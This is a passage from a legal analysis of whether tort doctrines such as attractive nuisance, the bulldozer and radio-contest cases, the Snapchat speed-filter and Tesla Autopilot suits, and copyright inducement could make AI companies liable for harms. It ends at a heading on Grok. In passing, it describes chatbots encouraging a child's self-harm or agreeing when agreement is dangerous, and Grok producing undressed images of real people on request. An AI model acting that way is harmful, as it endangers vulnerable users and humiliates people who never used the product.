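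In *United Zinc & Chemical Company v. Britt* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Holmes accepted that a landowner who leaves out something certain to attract children young enough to "follow a bait as mechanically as a fish" might in effect have invited them. But he wrote that "temptation is not invitation" and that courts should apply the principle very cautiously. Nobody had shown that the boys could see the water from anywhere they had a right to be, or that it had drawn them onto the land. Without that proof, the company had no duty to protect them, even from a hidden poison.

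Justice Clarke dissented, joined by Chief Justice Taft and Justice Day. In a photograph, the cellar looked like an attractive swimming pool with brick sides. Several paths crossed the site, there were houses nearby, and the company had not put up a fence or sign. Clarke thought a jury should decide whether the company should have expected children, because reasonable people could disagree about it. Later that year, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Britt* in the case of an eight-year-old who had climbed to the top girder of a bridge. The boy had looked for a policeman first and admitted he would not have climbed if he had seen one.

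### From invitation to foreseeable harm

If the law treats a lure as an invitation, a child can recover damages only when the dangerous thing itself drew him onto the land. A boy who climbed a fence to fetch his ball and then found a poisoned pool would have no claim, although the pool was as dangerous to him as to a boy who came to swim. It is hard to see why a child's reason for entering should matter.

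The American Law Institute dropped the fiction in its first Restatement, in 1934, and kept it out of the second, in 1965. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Bennett v. Stanley* (2001) reprints Section 339 of the 1965 version, which makes a possessor of land liable for physical harm to trespassing children from an artificial condition if five things are true:

- (a) The possessor knows, or has reason to know, that children are likely to trespass in that place.
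- (b) The possessor knows or has reason to know of the condition, and realises or should realise that it involves an unreasonable risk of death or serious bodily harm to those children.
- (c) Because of their youth, the children do not discover the condition, or do not realise the risk of meddling with it or coming near it.
- (d) The usefulness of keeping the condition, and the burden of removing the danger, are slight compared with the risk to the children.
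- (e) The possessor fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or otherwise protect the children.

None of the five conditions requires that the danger lured the child onto the land, so the name "attractive nuisance" has been misleading for decades. Attraction matters only as evidence that the landowner should have expected children.

Ohio refused to adopt the turntable cases in 1907 and still had not adopted them at the end of the century. It changed its position after a case about a swimming pool. Jeffrey and Stacey Stanley had bought a house with an unused pool, removed the tarp and some of the fencing, and let rainwater collect to a depth of more than six feet. The pool had tadpoles, frogs, slimy sides and no ladders. In March 1997 the five-year-old next door, Chance Lattea, apparently went to look at the frogs and fell in. His mother, Cher Bennett, seems to have drowned trying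 to save him.

The lower courts threw out the family's case because Ohio law required the Stanleys only to avoid wanton or wilful misconduct toward trespassers. The Supreme Court of Ohio adopted Section 339 and sent the case back. It noted that Ohio was by then one of only three states that had neither created a special duty to trespassing children nor abolished the distinctions between kinds of visitor. The court also held that a parent who enters the land to rescue a child from such a danger is owed the same ordinary care as the child.

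The doctrine still gives landowners a good deal of protection. Comments to Section 339, which the Ohio court quoted, exclude conditions whose risk is obvious even to children, and dangers the owner could remove only by seriously interfering with a legitimate use of the land. A landowner who meets conditions (a) to (d) only has to take ordinary care. The court described the Bennetts' case as "by no means a guaranteed winner".

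California went further and made the doctrine unnecessary. Even before that, its courts had applied the first Restatement generously. In *King v. Lennen* (1959), the California Supreme Court let parents sue over an eighteen-month-old who drowned in a neighbour's pool. The water was dirty and opaque, and the owners let a cow, two dogs and three horses roam nearby. The court disapproved earlier decisions that had treated water as too common a danger to support a claim, because a toddler may be unable to understand even a common danger. Justice Spence objected in dissent that landowners might now be liable for accidents on a sandpile.

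Then, in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the same court stopped basing a landowner's duty on whether the injured person was a trespasser, a guest or a customer, and held that landowners owed everyone ordinary care. The California Court of Appeal applied this rule to children in *Beard v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co.* (1970). Alfred Beard, aged fourteen, had lost both legs trying to hop a slow freight train. The trial judge ended his case because it did not meet conditions (c) and (d). The appeals court held that those conditions no longer limited his claim. Trespassing children had needed an exception only because trespassers normally could not sue for carelessness, and after *Rowland* they could.

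California no longer treats attractive nuisance as a separate rule, and many suits against AI companies are likely to involve California law because OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

### Public nuisance is a different claim

Attractive nuisance, which concerns injuries to trespassing children, has little in common with public nuisance apart from the word "nuisance". A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as the use of a highway or a clean river. A government usually brings the claim, and a private person can normally sue only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

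School districts and local governments are suing social media companies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, alleging that the companies designed their platforms to make minors use them compulsively. They bring public nuisance and negligence claims under the laws of nineteen states. A city might one day bring a similar public nuisance claim over an AI product to recover what it spent on the consequences. Attractive nuisance, by contrast, compensates an individual child for an injury.

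### Bulldozers and car keys

Some courts have used similar reasoning where the person who gave in to temptation was an adult or nearly one and the victim was a stranger. These cases are more relevant to AI than the turntable cases because many victims of AI misuse, like the colleague in the image-editor example, never used the product.

The California Supreme Court at first held, in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), that a car owner owed no duty to a motorcyclist hit by a thief driving her car. Mrs. Stanley had parked on a San Francisco street and left the key in the ignition. The thief hit Robert Richards about a quarter of an hour after taking the car.

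Justice Roger Traynor was willing to assume that theft was foreseeable, but he would not impose a duty because many foreseeable risks create no legal duty. He argued mainly that leaving the key in a car is less risky than lending it, since a lender knows that someone else will drive the car, while leaving the key only raises the chance of that. Lending is not negligent unless the owner has reason to think the borrower incompetent, so leaving the key could hardly be more negligent. A statute also capped the liability of owners who lent their cars, and Traynor thought it would be strange to leave owners' liability for a thief's driving unlimited. He added that people ordinarily have no duty to control the conduct of others without some special relationship.

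A year later he wrote an opinion reaching the opposite result. Builders had left two 26-ton bulldozers on a mesa in San Diego County over a weekend. One had a working lock, but there was evidence that the other had only a padlock that did not stop anyone from pressing the starter. On Sunday evening three young men aged 17, 18 and 20, who had been drinking, went up to race them. They started the second bulldozer and drove it around for 15 to 30 minutes. When they found that they could not stop it, they pointed it at a canyon and abandoned it. It went down the hill, across a freeway and through a house, seriously injuring the occupants, and stopped about a mile away.

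In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the California Supreme Court held that builders who left a bulldozer unlocked owed a duty to the people below. Traynor reasoned that these bulldozers, unlike parked cars, aroused curiosity, and people had been known to climb on them. Someone who starts a bulldozer out of curiosity probably cannot control it. The possible harm was enormous, and a simple lock would have prevented it. The young men's deliberate misconduct did not excuse the builders, because the risk of such misconduct was part of what made leaving the machine unlocked careless.

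The case clearly resembles *Stout*, down to the missing lock, but Traynor based the duty on ordinary negligence rather than Section 339. A jury had found in the builders' favour, and the trial judge had ordered new trials. The Supreme Court upheld that order, so its decision did not itself make the builders pay.

Courts applied the bulldozer rule narrowly. In *Holder v. Reber* (1956), a California appeals court declined to extend it to "a mere passenger car". The California Supreme Court expanded the exception slightly in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), where it looked for "special circumstances" that made a theft unusually likely or unusually dangerous. Two roofers had left a loaded two-ton truck overnight on the skid row of Redding, unlocked and with the key in it. An unidentified thief drove it, weaving, into a head-on collision that seriously injured a father and son. The court cited the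 many drunks on the street, the long time the truck would be left there, and most people's inability to drive a two-ton truck. It restored the jury's verdicts for the victims.

Other states split over the car-key cases. An Illinois statute prohibited drivers from leaving the key in an unattended car, and the state's supreme court read it as protecting people whom thieves might injure. San Francisco had a similar ordinance, but its drafters had specified that it would not affect civil suits, so it did not help Richards.

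### Attempts to use the doctrine online

Tammy Rodriguez's eleven-year-old daughter, Selena, died by suicide in July 2021 after what the family described as an addiction to Instagram and Snapchat. Rodriguez's complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *Mother's Lawsuit Attempts To Hold Snapchat, Instagram Responsible For Her Daughter's Suicide* (2022), alleged that Meta and Snap had designed the apps "to be attractive nuisances to underage users". The alleged dangers included anonymous adults who contact girls to exploit them.

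In the same sentence, the complaint called these children "business invitees". Landowners already owe invitees ordinary care, so invitees do not need the attractive nuisance doctrine. The complaint seems to have used the phrase "attractive nuisance" for its emotional force, while its legal claims rested on ordinary negligence and product liability.

Techdirt thought the suit was unlikely to survive a motion to dismiss, partly because the mother knew something was wrong. She had tried to limit her daughter's use, and a therapist had told her that she, the therapist, had never seen a patient so addicted to social media. The mother's knowledge is a reasonable argument against claiming that the companies should have warned her. It would matter less under Section 339, because condition (c) concerns what the child understood. *King* also let juries decide whether a parent had been careless in letting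 a child play unattended, since even very young children can't always be supervised.

A later ruling shows that a court may be unwilling to treat a platform like an unfenced pool. Courthouse News reported that Judge Rogers, in the federal social media litigation, dismissed claims that the companies had breached a duty to protect minors from adult predators, though she let the plaintiffs try again. She objected that the plaintiffs had alleged only that the companies sought more use by minors while "knowing or having reason to know" that predators were also on the platforms. Such knowledge covers much of conditions (a) and (b). But predators are people rather than conditions on land, and Mrs. Stanley's case shows that courts are reluctant to make anyone responsible for controlling other people.

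No published ruling appears to apply attractive nuisance to an AI system, and no scholarly article seems to work out the argument, so anyone who raises the doctrine against an AI company will be arguing by analogy. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal post on suits over self-harm and violence, leaves the courts to decide whether existing law is sufficient.

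### Testing the five conditions

The opening words of Section 339 limit it to possessors of land and children who trespass on it, and an app is not land. But courts sometimes extend a rule to something new when the reasons for it apply equally well, so it is still worth checking whether the five conditions fit.

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or romantic partner, and its terms restrict it to adults. A twelve-year-old girl enters a false date of birth and talks to it every night for months. She seriously injures herself after the chatbot encourages her to. In the other, more familiar case, an adult uses an image editor to make a fake nude of a colleague.

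| Condition | Chatbot used by a child | Image editor used by an adult |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Children are likely to come | Fits, if the company had evidence of child users | Fails |
| (b) Risk of death or serious bodily harm | Fits for self-harm, but not for distress alone | Usually fails |
| (c) Youth hides the risk | Probably fits | Fails |
| (d) Usefulness and burden are slight beside the risk | Depends on which feature is at issue | May fit, but the risk must be to children |
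| (e) No reasonable care | A jury question | A jury question, as in any negligence case |

Condition (a) may be easier to prove against the chatbot company than against a landowner. In the 1986 Ohio case *Elliott v. Nagy*, pool owners escaped liability because they could not have foreseen that a nineteen-month-old would be visiting her grandparents nearby and wander into their yard. The Stanleys, by contrast, knew that young children lived next door and had seen them outside alone. A chatbot company also has a written record of what each visitor told it, which the Stanleys did not. If the girl kept mentioning her sixth-grade teacher, the company would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know about her. A general awareness that some children lie about their age would also be evidence, though weaker.

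Condition (b) restricts the claim to physical danger, so months of misery without a physical injury would not be enough. Self-harm qualifies if the company knew or should have realised that its chatbot posed that risk to children. A company that launches a companion chatbot after the *Garcia* suit can hardly claim that it could not have imagined the risk.

The chatbot most resembles the Kansas pool on condition (c). A twelve-year-old may know that she is talking to software without realizing that she could come to depend on it, or that it might agree with her when agreement is dangerous. The company would answer that she knew she was breaking the rules. The boy on the bridge knew that too, and looked for a policeman before he climbed. But condition (c) concerns whether a child understands the danger, and a child can know that something is forbidden without understanding why it is dangerous.

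Attractive nuisance is harder to apply to older children. In Alfred Beard's case, the trial judge relied on earlier California decisions in which courts took fourteen-year-olds to have accepted the risks of boarding a moving train. Sewell Setzer III, the boy in *Garcia*, was also fourteen, but a friendly chatbot doesn't look dangerous the way a moving train does. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Sewell's family noticed that he had quit the basketball team and was shutting himself in his room, and found him a tutor and a therapist. His mother discovered his relationship with the chatbot only after his death. If the adults around him missed the danger, it would be odd to insist that he must have seen it.

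Legislators could use a presumption to remove the argument that an AI system's risks were obvious to a minor. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes a proposal to presume that these risks are not "open and obvious" to users under 18. The advocacy group worries about its effect on small open-source developers, who have little control over what others do with their models.

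Condition (d) depends largely on what counts as the dangerous "condition". If it is the whole chatbot, the company can point to all the adults who enjoy it. If it is romantic role-play with a user who has said she is twelve, or the chatbot's failure to interrupt when she talks about hurting herself, it has almost no usefulness. The burden is harder to estimate. Checking everyone's age costs money and requires adults to hand over personal information, while acting on what a user has already typed is much less intrusive. The comment that protects legitimate uses of land would give the company an argument against checking ages, but only a weak one against acting on what users type. Condition (e) adds only the usual negligence question of whether the company took reasonable care.

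So the girl could plausibly satisfy all five conditions, if a court overlooked the absence of land. The company would then owe her a duty of ordinary care, but she can already argue for that duty under ordinary negligence, because the company's conduct created a risk of physical harm to her. Attractive nuisance gave children an exception to the rule that limited landowners' duties to trespassers, and no equivalent rule lets a software company be careless towards its users. The doctrine would therefore add almost nothing to her case. It would not help with purely emotional harm either, where negligence law is weakest, because Section 339 is also limited to physical harm.

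The old cases might still help her when the company argues that she lied about her age and was never an authorised user, which amounts to calling her a trespasser. *Stout* is a good reply because the Supreme Court held that the care expected of a child depends on the child's maturity, and it did not let a railway escape liability for its own negligence just because the boy had no right to be on its turntable. A judge could accept that reasoning without extending attractive nuisance to software.

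The image editor fits the doctrine much worse. The customer is an adult who understands what he is doing, so conditions (a) and (c) fail, and the colleague's humiliation is not death or serious bodily harm. A filter might be a small burden compared with the harm it prevents, but condition (d) covers only risks to children. The remaining argument, that the company failed to take reasonable care, is an ordinary negligence claim.

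The claim still fails if the customer is a child. If a fourteen-year-old made fake nudes of a classmate, the company might well have had reason to expect users his age, and he might not have understood how much damage he would do. But Section 339 protects the child who meddles with the danger. Ohio extended it to a mother who died trying to save her son, because her death grew out of the danger to him. That reasoning does not cover the classmate, because the boy who made the images was never in danger.

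*Richardson* is a better precedent for both victims because it protects strangers from a tempting machine that somebody else sets in motion. An image editor that undresses people on request is known to attract people who will misuse it, and the company could have added a safeguard. But the cases differ. The house was in the bulldozer's way by chance, while the customer chose his colleague deliberately. The bulldozer's victims suffered physical injuries and property damage. The young men also took the bulldozer without permission, whereas the company deliberately gives its customers access to the editor.

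Traynor's comparison with lending both hurts and helps AI companies. He thought that handing someone a car creates a greater risk than leaving a key in it, which makes an AI company look worse than Mrs. Stanley. But he also said that a lender is not negligent unless he has some reason to think the borrower is unfit to drive. An AI company could say it had no such reason for most customers, but it would have trouble saying so about a customer whose last forty requests were for nude pictures of women he works with.

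## Does it matter that the company's own design or advertising invites the use?

Nearly every product can be misused, but sometimes a company also gives its customers a reason to misuse it. In NPR's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving* (2021), Irina Raicu, who directed an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, suggested that a company's responsibility for a new feature depends on what the feature allows, invites and gives people an incentive to do. In the main American cases, courts have considered such invitations under ordinary negligence and products liability law rather than under a separate rule. An invitation can make misuse easier to foresee and can weaken a company's argument that it had no duty to control its customers.

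### A radio contest on the freeway

On 16 July 1970, the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent a disc jockey called The Real Don Steele around the city in a conspicuous red car and kept announcing where he was going. The first listener to find him and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won cash and a short on-air interview. KHJ had 48% of the area's teenage audience, while its nearest rival had 13%. One announcer joked that he was warning listeners "so that you can get your kids out of the street".

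Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, drove separately to a theatre where Steele had stopped, and found that someone else had already won. Both decided to follow him to the next stop, and they jockeyed for position behind his car at up to 80 miles per hour. When Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned, killing the man inside. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a police officer, then followed Steele again and collected a cash prize.

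The man's wife and children won $300,000 from Baime and the station. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict against KHJ in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). KHJ pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for the court, replied that this argument would leave the first victim of any danger without compensation. Steele had also testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop.

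KHJ's better argument was that people ordinarily have no duty to control what others do, the principle that had helped Mrs. Stanley when a thief took her car. Mosk held that this principle protects someone who fails to step in to prevent harm. KHJ had itself created the danger by setting off the chase, so it owed ordinary care to other people on the road. Following *Richardson v. Ham*, the bulldozer case, he held that the young drivers' recklessness did not excuse the station.

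The invitation also affected the comparison of risks and benefits. A car's speed is useful to its owner even if some owners abuse it. But the only benefits of the chase were entertainment and advertising revenue, and KHJ could have gained both from a contest that did not send teenagers racing across the city.

The station warned that the decision would make a department store liable whenever a customer got hurt rushing to a "while-they-last" sale. Mosk thought the comparison was poor because a shop with limited stock cannot help causing some haste, whereas KHJ had deliberately set up a competition on public streets and kept urging listeners on during it. The distinction is sensible, but it makes *Weirum* hard to use against AI companies, since few of them will have done anything as blatant as broadcasting live instructions to the people who caused the harm.

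### Snapchat's speed filter

Snap added a speed filter to Snapchat, its photo-sharing app, in 2013. The filter recorded how fast a user was moving and printed the speed over a photo or video that the user could share. NPR connected the filter to crashes that killed three young women in Philadelphia in 2015, five people in Florida in 2016 and three young men in Wisconsin in 2017.

Snap moved the feature to a less prominent part of the app, added a warning against using it while driving, and at some point capped the driving speed that users could share at 35 miles per hour. It removed the feature altogether in June 2021, explaining that hardly anyone used it. That explanation would not help Snap much under a risk-utility test, since it suggests that users would have lost very little if the company had removed the filter years earlier. The cap shows that a safer version was possible too. (Federal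 courts do not let a plaintiff use such later changes to prove a defect, although they may admit them if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible.)

The Wisconsin crash led to the better-known lawsuit. On the evening of 28 May 2017, Jason Davis, 17, was driving two friends along a country road at up to 123 miles per hour. Landen Brown, 20, who was in the front passenger seat, opened the speed filter. Minutes later the car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, hit a tree and caught fire. All three died.

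Landen's parents and those of the third young man, Hunter Morby, sued Snap for negligent design. They complained about both the filter and Snapchat's trophies and other rewards, which users earned without being told how. Many users allegedly suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles per hour would earn a reward. The parents also alleged that Snap had plenty of notice from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and at least one earlier lawsuit.

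The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the statute that generally shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Kim Wardlaw reasoned that the parents were suing Snap over its own design, not over anything a user had posted. *Lemmon* matters here mostly because the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash or whether Snap had been careless.

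The trial judge, Michael Fitzgerald, considered causation in March 2022 and let the case continue. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the ruling at length in *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?* Snap had suggested that people would use the filter safely while walking, jogging or riding a train, boat or Ferris wheel, which Fitzgerald found "highly implausible". In his view, the filter encouraged reckless driving even without the trophies, because it measured only speed and most of the app's users were minors or young adults. A company can therefore invite misuse through design alone, without advertising.

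The other lawsuit began with a crash in Georgia in September 2015. Christal McGee was driving 107 miles per hour when she hit the back of Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. According to the complaint, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 so she could post it on Snapchat.

Snap defended itself much as an AI company would. Its terms of use prohibited any illegal use of the app, and people who opened the filter saw a pop-up message that read, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive." The trial judge ruled that McGee had broken the chain of causation by ignoring both. An appeals court then ruled for Snap on a different ground, that a manufacturer has no duty to design against a third party's intentional and wrongful misuse.

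The Supreme Court of Georgia disagreed in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022). Justice Colvin wrote that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce the reasonably foreseeable risks of its designs, and that this duty has no blanket exception for someone else's deliberate or wrongful use. The court listed Snap's warning among the alleged facts that made the danger foreseeable, which is the opposite of how the Indiana court treated the label on the explosive drum. It also noted that Snap kept updating the app after people had downloaded it. If Snap released new versions after learning how drivers were using the filter, it had repeated chances to fix the problem. AI makers are in the same position because they constantly revise their services.

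Snap complained that the Maynards wanted to make it responsible for controlling its users. Colvin replied that the allegations of encouragement created no new duty to control users, but were evidence on the usual issues of foreseeability, breach and causation. This is probably the most useful statement in any of these cases on the effect of an invitation. An invitation helps a plaintiff prove the ordinary elements of her claim, but she must still prove all of them.

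Justice Bethel, joined by Justice LaGrua, dissented. He would have held that the manufacturer of a legal product has to anticipate only lawful uses, although he left open the case of a product designed solely for crime. Justice Warren, who agreed with the result, thought his argument was intuitively appealing but could find no legal authority for it. She worried more about the cost of defending a lawsuit that a company will eventually win.

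In January 2023 the state's Court of Appeals also held that the Maynards had adequately alleged proximate cause. In *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2023), Presiding Judge Doyle pointed to the driver's alleged remarks, including "I want to hit 100". Someone else's wrongful act does not protect a company that had reasonable grounds to expect it.

Goldman criticizes these decisions. In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, he warns that *Maynard* exposes every internet service to possible liability when criminals misuse its tools, and that the court's technical discussion of negligence obscured important questions about free speech. He is right that foreseeability alone would expose the makers of many tools to liability. But a similar case against Apple suggests that it can matter whether the company invited the use. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using the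 FaceTime video-calling app at highway speed had crashed into another car. A California appeals court dismissed the claim that Apple should have blocked FaceTime for drivers, partly because nothing Apple did had induced the reckless driving. Fitzgerald and Colvin both distinguished the FaceTime litigation on similar grounds, although Colvin did so in a part of the opinion that lacked a majority.

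All of these rulings came before trial. In the Maynards' case, a jury would have heard the driver's own explanation of what she was doing. The Wisconsin parents had a picture that Landen took, but no one survived who could explain why Jason was speeding.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that has been the subject of a trial, needs an attentive driver at all times. Its instructions warn people to use it only on limited-access divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic. But its name suggests a more capable system, as did a 2016 promotional film, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

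The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It concluded that drivers expected more from the system than it could deliver, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Misuse apparently played a part in at least thirteen fatal crashes. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. These findings do not decide any lawsuit, but they make it hard for Tesla to argue that it could not have foreseen inattentive drivers.

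*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He was on a two-lane road, where the manual said not to use Autopilot, and was pressing the accelerator himself, doing about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

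Tesla had usually answered such claims by blaming the driver, and this driver had done much wrong. But Marquette Law School notes that for the first time the victims were third parties, who had not misused anything. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury could find the design defective both for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and for doing too little to make sure they were watching.

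The car warned drivers when it detected inattention, and switched Autopilot off if they ignored the warnings. Drivers called this a "strikeout", but they could get Autopilot back by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla dismissed this as speculation, and Judge Bloom left the question to the jury.

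She also allowed a claim for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This made it easier for the plaintiffs to use evidence about Tesla's attitude to safety, such as chief executive Elon Musk's statements that the cars had "superhuman sensors" and that human intervention would soon make them less safe. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer told jurors that even choosing the word "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

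In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash (Claims Journal, 2026). It put most of the blame on the driver, who had misused the car and had already settled, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the amounts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two figures are only Tesla's third of the compensation.

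Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to throw out the jury's decision, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. She refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc.* (2026), a case page whose latest entry is from July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

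The business groups supporting Tesla in the appeal argue that a reasonably safe car does not become defective because a reckless driver can misuse it. Their brief, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), describes three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: software to stop Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups say that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the braking system might have caused collisions by stopping for hazards that did not exist. They also say that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering any.

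This is a serious argument about design, and the groups may be right that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Their claim that ordinary consumers knew they had to supervise Autopilot and would not have expected the car to save them is weaker. Consumers' expectations of a car depend partly on what its maker tells them, and Tesla had told them that the driver was there for legal reasons. The jury did not have to explain how much the marketing influenced its decision, so we cannot tell from *Benavides* whether the name or the film was decisive.

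The Florida attorney general's office made a filing in the appeal, and a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in a state Senate committee in March, Electrek reports. Its sponsor can reintroduce it next session.

### Copyright's inducement rule

Copyright law has an explicit rule about inviting misuse, which developed from a dispute over Sony's home video recorder, the Betamax. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as taping a television programme to watch later. Sony was not liable merely because it knew that some customers would infringe.

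Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software, relied on that decision twenty years later. Their users mostly swapped copyrighted music and films, though the software had lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously revived the film and music companies' case against them. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim through its words or other active steps.

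The evidence against the two companies was strong. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had stopped from enabling piracy. They had not tried to develop filters, and they sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Supreme Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough to make them liable without other evidence of intent.

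The Court drew a sharper line between knowing about infringement and promoting it in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, kept serving customers whom music companies had repeatedly reported for piracy, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can show that intent by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, but not merely by proving that it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

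An AI company sued over an injury would want the copyright rule to apply, because it requires proof of intent. The company behind the imaginary image editor could then have received many complaints about fake nudes and still argue that it had only known about them. But copyright's rules on secondary liability come from decisions under a federal statute, and they determine when one party is liable for a wrong that someone else committed. A negligence claim is usually based on state law and concerns the company's own lack of care. KHJ was liable for a driver's death that nobody at the station wanted, because it should have foreseen the danger and could easily have avoided it. Under the copyright rule, the family would have had to prove that the station meant listeners to drive dangerously.

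The *Sony* rule also treats lawful uses differently from the risk-utility test. It protects a recorder as a whole if the recorder has substantial lawful uses, whereas a court applying the risk-utility test considers the particular feature that the plaintiff wants changed. An image editor may be excellent for restoring old photographs and still need a filter that blocks requests to undress people. Neither *Grokster* nor *Cox* binds a state court deciding whether a product was reasonably safe, though courts in injury cases may still find *Grokster* a useful guide to what counts as promotion, and defence lawyers will no doubt cite *Cox*.

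### What counts as an invitation

Rewards are probably the most persuasive evidence, because they give users a reason to do something dangerous. KHJ paid cash to whoever arrived first. Snap's rewards were more ambiguous, because the complaints described what users believed about the trophies, and the plaintiffs didn't have to prove at that stage that Snap ever gave one for speed. An AI service that ranked its users' most popular images and kept putting fake nudes at the top would be closer to KHJ.

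Names and presets reach every user. A driver who never opens the manual still knows that the system is called Autopilot, and he knows from experience that it will switch on wherever he is. Likewise, the company behind an image editor can say that a nude was the customer's idea if he typed the request into an empty box, but it could hardly say so if he picked "remove clothing" from a menu.

The person who misused a product may not have seen its advertising, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with names and presets. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla has made this argument in a separate case about its "self-driving" advertising, saying nobody has proved that all the buyers in the group saw the statement at issue. In an injury claim, an advertisement the user never saw can still help show that the company foresaw the misuse, but it is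 poor evidence that the company caused it. The colleague would therefore want to know how the customer heard of the "unrestricted" editor. Under the copyright rule, it matters less who saw an advertisement. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court was willing to count promotional material that StreamCast might never have released, because it showed what the company was trying to do.

Internal messages can similarly show that a company meant an apparently innocent feature to attract a certain kind of use, or that managers knew it did and left it alone. The messages are not themselves an invitation, because customers never see them. They may also persuade a jury to award punitive damages. The jurors in *Benavides* saw internal Tesla evidence as well as the company's marketing, which Electrek considers more important than the size of the verdict. Plaintiffs normally get such documents only after surviving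 a motion to dismiss, which is one reason companies fight so hard at that stage.

Companies reply that they are entitled to make a lawful product sound exciting, and that doing so does not encourage abuse, even though some buyers will always take excitement too far. Much case law supports them. In *Ely v. General Motors* (1996), a Texas appeals court rejected a claim that General Motors had breached a duty to the public by advertising that a car could exceed the speed limit. *Schemel* had reached the same result, although Colvin notes that the Seventh Circuit later overruled it to the extent that it rested on *Evans*. In 1965, Georgia's high court held that a service station was not legally responsible for a collision after its employees made loud noises to attract passing motorists, because the noise was not likely to make a driver stop watching the road and break traffic laws.

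The reply is strongest when the advertised quality is valuable to people who use the product properly. A powerful engine helps a driver overtake safely, and most people who hear a noisy service station just look round. The reply is much weaker when the misuse is most of the appeal, as Fitzgerald thought it was for a filter that displayed nothing except speed. A customer might take the word "unrestricted" to mean that he can make as many pictures as he likes, in any style, or that the editor has no filters against nudity. On its own, the word would probably not prove that the company invited anyone to undress a colleague. If the advertisement also showed a clothed woman next to an edited picture of her in her underwear, it would be difficult to read it as anything but that invitation. A later section covers the marketing of Grok, which raises the same problem with real evidence.

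## Is an image tool that undressed real people on request a defective product?

The lawsuits over Grok closely resemble the hypothetical case of the image editor. For about two weeks from late December 2025, anyone with an account on X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask the chatbot to alter another user's photograph, and a great many people asked it to show the person in less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account. Some of the people in the pictures are suing xAI, which makes Grok, partly on the theory that Grok was a defective product. No court appears to have ruled on that theory yet. Much of the known history comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, although many of the dates and quotations in them come from xAI's own announcements and public posts.

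### What xAI offered, and to whom

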